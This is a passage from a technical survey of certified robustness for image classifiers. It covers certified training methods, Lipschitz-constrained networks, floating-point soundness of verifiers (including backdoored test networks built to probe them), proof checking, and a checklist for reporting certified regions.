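Even so, verifiers rarely certify these networks at the radius used in training. In the table above, adversarial training used a radius of 0.1, but the average certified half-width was at most 0.069. The gap is much wider on larger networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. The strong attack suite AutoAttack failed on 73 percent of the test images, but a complete verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2 percent of the first 500. It certified none at 8/255.

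Adversarial training does not discourage unstable ReLUs or weights whose effects cancel, because the attack evaluates the network only at individual inputs. Training has to include the verifier's bounds to produce large certified regions.

### Training against linear bounds

*Polyhedral envelope regularization*, the training method of Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, enlarges certified regions by pushing the planes that linear relaxation produces away from the training inputs. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

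γ · Σ max(0, 1 − dᵢ/α).

Here dᵢ is the distance to plane i, which is negative if the input is on the wrong side, and the sum runs over the few nearest planes. The constant α is the distance beyond which a plane no longer adds to the penalty, and γ sets the penalty's weight. Training therefore does not sacrifice accuracy to push distant planes even farther away.

On the square with half-width 0.7 in the example network, the plane is at a distance of 0.45, so the penalty is 0.36 with α = 0.7 and γ = 1. Raising the score of class A to 3.5 moves the plane to a distance of 0.7, and setting the weights of x2 to 0 instead moves it to 0.8. Both changes remove the penalty, but the first enlarges the true region around the input, while the second mainly makes the network easier to verify.

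The full method combines this penalty with adversarial training and measures the distances from the attacked image instead of the original. Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk compared it with other methods on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network misclassified and the percentage that each verifier did not certify as correctly classified throughout the cube.

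| Training | Misclassified | Not certified, linear relaxation | Not certified, interval bounds | Not certified, MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 24.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 27.0 | 85.4 | 100 | 88.5 |
| Worst-case loss from linear bounds | 39.3 | 53.8 | 100 | 48.0 |
| Worst-case loss from interval bounds | 46.7 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 58.8 |
| Polyhedral envelope, with adversarial | 26.7 | 57.7 | 100 | 47.9 |

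The envelope method certified about as many images as training directly on the linear bounds, but misclassified far fewer. The average certified half-width rose from 0.0015 with plain adversarial training to 0.0040 with the envelope method. It could not exceed 0.0078, because the experiment tested only one radius. Accuracy was probably better than with training on the linear bounds because the envelope penalty constrains the weights less. Their Euclidean norm was 95, compared with 18 for training on the linear bounds.

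The figures for interval training understate what it can do, because the experiment computed the bounds for only some of the training images in each step. The researchers note that this greatly harmed interval training on CIFAR-10. On the adversarially trained network, the MILP verifier certified fewer images than linear relaxation, probably because it ran out of time on many of them. With unlimited time, an exact verifier would certify at least as many of the same images as linear relaxation.

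Linear bounds work best for training at small radii. On digits, at radii of 0.1 and 0.2, the envelope method left fewer images uncertified than CROWN-IBP, which combines linear and interval bounds. The two were nearly equal at 0.3, and at 0.4 CROWN-IBP left 18.6 percent uncertified, compared with 20.1 percent for the envelope method. Most ReLUs are stable at small radii, so the linear bounds are accurate. At large radii, the bounds become looser and make the training loss harder to minimize.

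### Training with interval bounds

Interval training passes the whole cube around a training image through the network as intervals and computes the loss from the lowest margin that these bounds allow. Reducing this loss can enlarge the true region or tighten the bounds. In the example network, the provable margin on a square with half-width r is 3 − 4r − 2wr, where w is the size of the weight of x2, originally 1. Interval training therefore pushes w towards zero, although the true worst-case margin is 3 − 4r for any w up to 2.

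Mao and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. Interval training raised the tightness almost to 1, whereas training without interval bounds hardly changed it. Interval training also lowers accuracy, because tight interval bounds require the restrictive sign pattern described above.

After such training, interval bounds can even certify more images than linear relaxation. In Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk's experiment on a digit classifier with one hidden layer, interval bounds left 15 percent of the images uncertified, while linear relaxation left 87 percent. For a network trained on linear bounds, interval bounds left 69 percent uncertified and linear relaxation left 13 percent. A comparison of region sizes can therefore depend heavily on whether the verifier matches the training.

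The loosest bounds can work well for training because the quality of the final network depends on how well the optimization works as well as on how tight the bounds are. Mao et al. and De Palma both cite evidence that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to optimize, because it changes less smoothly as the weights change.

Interval training also changes the effect of width. At initialization, wider layers make interval bounds looser, but Mao and colleagues found that widening the network improved the certified accuracy of the best training methods, while deepening it did not. Training can remove most of the looseness that width causes, and the extra neurons restore some of the capacity lost to the sign pattern. Mao and colleagues also prove that, in linear networks, reducing the number of dimensions makes box bounds imprecise, so very narrow layers are a disadvantage.

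Newer methods use interval bounds more sparingly. SABR passes only a small box around an adversarial example through the network, instead of the whole cube. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. Neither method's loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst case, so a complete verifier has to certify the network after training. This is feasible because the interval part of the loss has made the bounds fairly tight. Mao and colleagues conclude that very tight bounds help robustness but are not generally necessary for it.

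### Certified accuracy in 2026 and its cost

Two methods from 2026 guide the training of the certifiable network with a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the values in the last hidden layer to resemble the teacher's, both for attacked images and for the interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-Cert, which trains the class probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's probabilities on the original images, and adds an ordinary interval loss.

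The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, which is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies at the stated half-width. All networks except SortNet have seven layers and use ReLUs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (AD-Cert's teachers) | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
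| Interval | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-Cert | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

AD-Cert's ordinary accuracy is lower than its teacher's by 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 20 points at 8/255, and 7 points on TinyImageNet. On handwritten digits the difference is below one point, and AD-Cert certifies 98.5 percent of the images at a half-width of 0.1 and 94.0 percent at 0.3. The difference is larger on harder data, such as ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, where De Palma reports an ordinary accuracy of 28.6 percent for AD-Cert and 40.3 percent for its teacher. AD-Cert's certified accuracy there is 14.1 percent at 1/255.

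The zeros in the first row come from only ten images per network, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. For TinyImageNet, De Palma tested 500 images on a similar teacher and certified 17.4 percent. At that rate, all ten images would fail about 15 percent of the time, so the two results are compatible, and the true figure for TinyImageNet may be well above zero.

The differences between CC-Dist and AD-Cert are small and depend on the setup. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and software, it certified 59.8 percent at 2/255 instead of 64.6. They acknowledge that more tuning might close part of that gap. CC-Dist had higher ordinary accuracy in every comparison, so the better choice depends on whether ordinary or certified accuracy matters more.

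These results also show how much certified accuracy is lost because of the verifier. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training Lipschitz-constrained networks, points out that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For AD-Cert at 8/255, the bounds are 35.8 and 36.7 percent, so a perfect verifier could add less than one point. At 2/255 the gap is 3.3 points. For the teacher at 8/255, attacks fail on 42 percent of the images, but the verifier certifies almost none. Certified training has therefore nearly closed the verification gap at 8/255, and most of the remaining shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the network's limited accuracy and robustness.

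The balance depends on the weight of the interval loss. On TinyImageNet, lowering this weight steadily increased AD-Cert's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bounds became too loose for the verifier.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A different kind of training limits the network's Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast its scores can change, so that dividing the margin by L gives a large radius. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on L, but it is often far too large on ordinary networks, so these methods design the layers to make the bound tight.

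For Euclidean distance, the ideal layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and so has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The Hadamard layers W = H/√n are orthogonal, so the product of their constants is 1 at any depth. This product is exact, although interval bounds are very loose for the same network. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

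The product can be tight even without orthogonal layers, as in the example network. Its first layer stretches Euclidean distances by at most 2√2 and its last by at most √2. The product is 4, which gives a radius of 3/4 = 0.75, exactly the radius of the largest disc. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same method gave only 0.5.

Until recently, these networks did not benefit much from size. According to Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters, and larger versions soon stopped improving. One reason was the cost of keeping matrices orthogonal, because earlier methods had to construct each matrix from other parameters by expensive operations. LipNeXt instead starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it at every training step by a small rotation,

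exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where A is a matrix whose transpose is −A. Large networks need small steps, so A is small and a few terms are enough. If its norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops after A²/2, which leaves an error of about 0.00002 at most. Once per pass through the training data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

Convolutions were another obstacle. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, moving some of the channels by one position in each direction and combining them with the orthogonal matrices. With these changes, the network scaled to between one and two billion parameters, and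 its certified accuracy was still improving with size. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 exceeded that of earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 percent.

A second line of work keeps ordinary layers and computes a better bound on L than the product. The most accurate bounds come from semidefinite programs, which optimize over whole matrices and become too large for big networks. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) replace the single large constraint with one for each layer, projected onto random low-dimensional subspaces. They report competitive accuracy and much better Lipschitz bounds on datasets up to ImageNet. But a matrix constraint that holds on some subspaces can fail in other directions, so a certificate still needs a bound on the full matrices.

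Most of these networks fix L at 1, while *LiST* treats it as adjustable. Multiplying all scores of a finished network by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. But the choice of L affects training, because the usual loss falls towards zero once the margin is large. With a larger L, even images close to the decision boundary can reach such margins, and training then does less to move the boundary away from them. A large L therefore tends to give higher ordinary accuracy, and a small L larger certified radii.

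As with randomized smoothing, Euclidean radii translate into very small cubes in high dimensions. Limiting the Lipschitz constant directly in the ℓ∞ norm, as SortNet does, works better for cubes. In the table above, SortNet certifies 40.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, more than any of the ReLU networks, but it is far behind the best of them at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where distillation raised ordinary accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy. He also suggests trying distillation on Lipschitz networks.

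## Checking that the guarantee holds for the deployed network

The certified accuracies above rely on proofs about a mathematical function computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed program computes something slightly different, the verifier may have bugs, and a prediction that stays constant around an input may not be what the user needs.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Many networks run in float32, a number format with 24 significant binary digits. In the example network, the box with half-widths 0.75 − 2⁻²⁴ in x1 and 1 in x2 has a smallest margin of 2⁻²², about 0.00000024, so an exact verifier certifies it.

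The certificate can fail when the network runs in float32 at (0.75 − 2⁻²⁴, 0.75), which lies in the box. The first hidden neuron should be 2.25 − 2⁻²³, but float32 cannot represent that number and rounds it to 2.25. The second is 0.75 − 2⁻²³, which float32 can represent. Their sum rounds to 3, so the two classes tie. A program that does the same calculation in a different order, starting from 3 and subtracting the neurons one at a time, gets a positive margin of 2⁻²³.

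The order in which a deployed network adds the terms of a sum can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretically sound verifiers, which bound the exact output, from practically sound ones, which bound every output the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that interval bounds cover the deployed result of a sum if the verifier adds the terms in the same order and at the same precision. If the order is unknown, the bounds can miss results that occur.

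### Verifiers tested on backdoored networks

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues hid backdoors in a convolutional digit classifier. A detector neuron computes a sum such as

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴,

which is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64, a format with 53 digits. The result switches the network between normal and wrong predictions. Other detectors respond to the order of addition. The hardest one adds 512 ones, then a very large number, and then subtracts that number. From left to right this gives 512, but if the large number comes first, every added 1 disappears in rounding and the result is 0.

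The networks classified 98.11 percent of the test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11 percent when the backdoor was active. With the easiest order detector, processing ten images at a time on a graphics processor instead of one was enough to switch between normal operation and the backdoor.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should certify none of them. "Found" means that the verifier passed this test, and "missed" means that it failed.

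| Verifiers | Precision | Easy order | Medium order | Hard order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

MIPVerify is the MILP tool of Tjeng and colleagues, and β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on the medium detector to luck, for example because wider intervals happened to include the dangerous value.

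The precision failure is the most worrying in practice, because it is easy to verify a network in float64 and then run it in float32. The hard order detector did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so that failure depends on an order that could occur but that they did not observe. The verifiers also had no information about the deployment environment. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier and expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment.

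### Regions at the decision boundary

These backdoors require an attacker who controls the weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined what rounding does to ordinary networks, using a certifier that divides the margin by a Lipschitz bound and calculates with exact fractions. For each of three image classifiers, Murray bisected between test images and adversarial examples to find inputs right next to the decision boundary, and collected 30 false certificates.

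The false certificates had tiny radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32. In float16, which has only 11 significant bits, the radii reached 9 × 10⁻³. At the usual Euclidean radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack found no false certificate for any test image.

Ordinary rounding therefore matters mainly when the margin is almost zero. Methods that enlarge a region as far as possible are designed to bring the margin close to zero. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes an earlier attack that misled two verifiers by searching for inputs whose distance from the boundary almost equals the tested radius.

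Regions from an exact verifier are the most vulnerable to rounding error. On the example network, an exact verifier extends the region to a half-width of 0.75, where the true margin is zero. Linear relaxation stops at a half-width of 0.6, where the true margin is still 0.6, far more than any rounding error there. A less precise verifier therefore certifies a smaller region but leaves some margin for rounding error, although we can't rely on that margin without knowing its size.

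### What a required margin repairs

A simple remedy is to certify a region only if the margin exceeds some positive δ. In the example network, δ = 0.001 reduces the largest square's half-width only from 0.75 to 0.74975. The remedy is sound if δ is larger than the difference between the exact and the computed margin everywhere in the region. This difference can be large, so a bound on it has to be established for each network.

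Murray demonstrated this by adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelling it in the output layer. The change has almost no effect in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. An attack then refuted 24 of those certificates, and 370 (7.9 percent) on a CIFAR-10 network with a similar change. All the images involved had ordinary 8-bit pixel values.

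Murray also shows how to compute a sufficient margin. The new test is

computed margin − Lε − (E₀ + E) > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin and ε the radius. E₀ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the reference input, and E bounds it at every input in the ball. The test needs both because L applies only to the exact network. The proof goes from the computed to the exact margin at the reference input, uses L to reach any other input in the ball, and returns to the computed margin there. The deployed network has no Lipschitz constant of its own, since rounding can cause a jump of fixed size between inputs that are arbitrarily close.

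The error bound grows from layer to layer. If D is the bound before a layer, the bound after it is

αD + β.

α is the largest factor by which the layer can amplify an existing error, and β is the new rounding error the layer adds. β increases with the size of the numbers in the layer, so the manipulated networks fail the test. The bound on each weighted sum holds in whatever order its terms are added, which addresses one of the problems Szász and colleagues raised. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format.

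The new test rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. On digits, the share of certified images fell only from 95.7 to 95.5 percent. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.1 to 18.9 percent, but using measurements from a float64 run of the network raised it to 33.0 percent. The test certified nothing in float16. The theory covers standard rounding but not fused operations or special low-precision hardware.

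Few other verifiers account for rounding in the deployed network. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. ERAN, which includes DeepPoly, can allow for rounding, but in float32 it then certifies far fewer images. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified fell from 41.3 to 3.0 percent, even though the allowance was too small to be sound.

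Another approach translates the network into C and gives it to a general program verifier. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 instances. In one configuration, ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers. CBMC solved 371 but gave 121 wrong answers, all false alarms.

### Checking the verifier's own work

Verifiers also round their own calculations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes attacks that exploit this rounding to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, both for linear models and for a network checked with a prominent verifier. The proposed defence is rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

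Ordinary bugs can do more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A bug then made the certifier's Lipschitz constants far too small. It counted 98.42 percent of the test digits as correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 digits. A second bug made the certifier accept any input whose scores were all equal.

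They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that whenever it certifies an output, the exact network is robust there. Murray later refuted this certifier. The proof was correct, but it did not cover rounding in the network. Exact fractions also made the program slow, and one CIFAR-10 layer took tens of hours. Murray's version takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network because it does most of this work in float64 and tracks the error. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

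Large verifiers are too complex to prove correct in this way. Instead, they can write out a proof of each result for a much smaller program to check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that Marabou's proofs consist of a tree of cases and an application of the Farkas lemma. This lemma states that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of the inequalities is an obvious contradiction.

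On the example network's square with half-width 0.7, one case has both ReLUs on. A counterexample in this case would need 4x1 ≥ 3, but the square requires x1 ≤ 0.7. Multiplying the second inequality by 4 gives 4x1 ≤ 2.8, which contradicts the first. The certificate for this case consists of the weights on the two inequalities, 1 and 4. Checking such weights takes only multiplication and addition, though finding them may take a long search. The checker also has to confirm that the tree covers every case.

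The proof checker can also make errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. A later checker for Marabou's proofs has been proved correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes weights that are exact fractions. The main practical obstacle is the size of the proofs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps, which made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller but increased verification time by 7 to 20 percent.

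### What TorchLean proves and what it trusts

TorchLean, the framework of George and colleagues, puts both the network and the proof in the proof assistant Lean. It represents the network as a graph of operations with exact definitions. Other programs, including α,β-CROWN, may supply bounds. A checker then recomputes or checks the bound at each step of the graph and tests the final margin. The intended theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate, the property holds for the graph.

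Several components remain outside the proof:

- the programs that run on graphics processors
- Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers
- some bounds on functions such as exponentials, which come from an external library

TorchLean has its own bit-level model of float32 that Lean can prove theorems about, but computing with this model is slow. One step in designing a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch.

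The robustness results are limited so far. For a linear classifier of 8-by-8-pixel digits, the checker certified 318 of 360 test images at a half-width of 0.02. On 30 problems from the verification competition, intervals certified none and CROWN bounds certified six. An external program found bounds for 13, but those bounds count as proved only after the checker accepts them. The competition test used Lean's fast numbers, so the six certificates depend on a trusted component.

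Even a checked proof can apply to a different network from the one deployed. George and colleagues list mismatches in padding, data types and preprocessing that let a program run normally but change what it computes. These mismatches often come from converting a network to another file format for verification.

### Proofs, probabilities and samples

A test with random inputs can easily miss rare failures. In the example network, the square with half-width 0.76 is not robust, but the counterexamples fill only 0.66 percent of it. A test with 100 random inputs from the square has a 52 percent chance of missing them all.

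If a share q of the region is misclassified, n random inputs from it all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If 4,603 random inputs all pass, we can therefore be 99 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the region is misclassified. This is useful for random errors, but an attacker can choose an input from that 0.1 percent.

The small share of images that are not adversarial can be concentrated in an important place, such as the corners nearest the original image. Dimitrov and colleagues often found that most samples in these corners were not adversarial, although the sampled regions averaged 95.5 percent adversarial. A corner that spans a tenth of the region's width in each of three dimensions makes up only a thousandth of its volume, so even a corner with no adversarial images lowers the region's average by just 0.1 percentage points.

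Sampling can also be part of a verifier. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) run random inputs through the network and use the observed values to estimate each neuron's range. These ranges are narrower than guaranteed ones, so the linear relaxation becomes tighter. Because a few unseen inputs could produce values far outside the estimates, they also use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large deviations, to bound the size of the error.

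Marzari and colleagues certified radii up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers, with at least 99 percent confidence. Part of this gain comes from a weaker guarantee, so the two kinds of radius shouldn't be ranked together. They present the method as a complement for problems on which formal verifiers give no answer. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the stated probability concerns only the estimate made from the vote count. If that estimate is right, the certificate covers the whole ball.

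### When the correct label changes inside the region

A correct proof may still certify the wrong behaviour. If a region is large enough to include inputs that belong to another class, a network that predicts the same class throughout the region misclassifies those inputs. None of the usual measures of region size accounts for this error.

If pixels range from 0 to 1, a cube with half-width 0.5 around any image contains the same uniform grey image, so no network can be certified at that size around both a 3 and a 7. Smaller cubes can also contain images that people would label differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports tests on digits altered by at most 0.4 per pixel to try to make people see a different digit. A network with certified robustness kept the original label on 96 of 100 such images. On the 50 made by hand,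 its labels differed from the human judges' 88 percent of the time. All the robust networks tested did worse on these images than an undefended one.

This failure is called excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing radii carefully and asking people when the correct label is unclear. The risk is probably small for changes of 2/255 to photographs. It is greater for non-uniform boxes, which let some pixels vary much more than others, and for explanations whose free features can take any value.

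A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and reject a region because of a counterexample whose new label is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, define these cases by a domain expert's judgement. Because experts could not label thousands of images, the study instead used nine other classifiers for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted any label that about 30 percent of them chose. In a manual check of the results for one network per dataset, 79 of 695 counterexamples on digits (11 percent) had a reasonable label, as did 35 of 615 on CIFAR-10 (6 percent). The paper reports 12.86 percent for digits, which does not match its counts.

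When the researchers allowed the network to choose any label that the other classifiers accepted for the original image, the number of verified digits rose only from 294 to 307, so most of the rejections were justified. The study does not measure how many *certified* regions contain inputs whose correct label has changed, and it relied on the researchers' judgment and other networks' outputs, not on independent experts.

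Another option is to change the property being verified. In *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025) accept a region if every misclassification in it has low confidence, measured by the network's own class probabilities. They add layers that encode this condition so that existing verifiers can check it. With ten classes and a threshold of 80 percent, a proof rules out misclassifications above 80 percent confidence, but a counterexample is only guaranteed to have at least 31 percent confidence, so it may fall below the threshold. The relaxed property allows larger regions, but it does not establish which label is correct, because a network can be confident and wrong. They also define a stricter property that limits how far confidence in the original class can fall.

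### What to report

A report on a certified region should state:

- the exact network file and preprocessing, and whether they match the deployed version
- the reference input, its correct label and the network's prediction
- the region's shape and limits, with the norm and input scale
- the property proved, including any required margin or confidence threshold
- the verifier, its version and settings, and whether a separate program checked the proof
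- the number format, software and hardware in use, and whether the proof covers their rounding and order of operations
- whether the result is a proof, a statistical bound or a sampling test, and what any stated probability refers to
- how anyone checked that the correct label stays the same throughout the region
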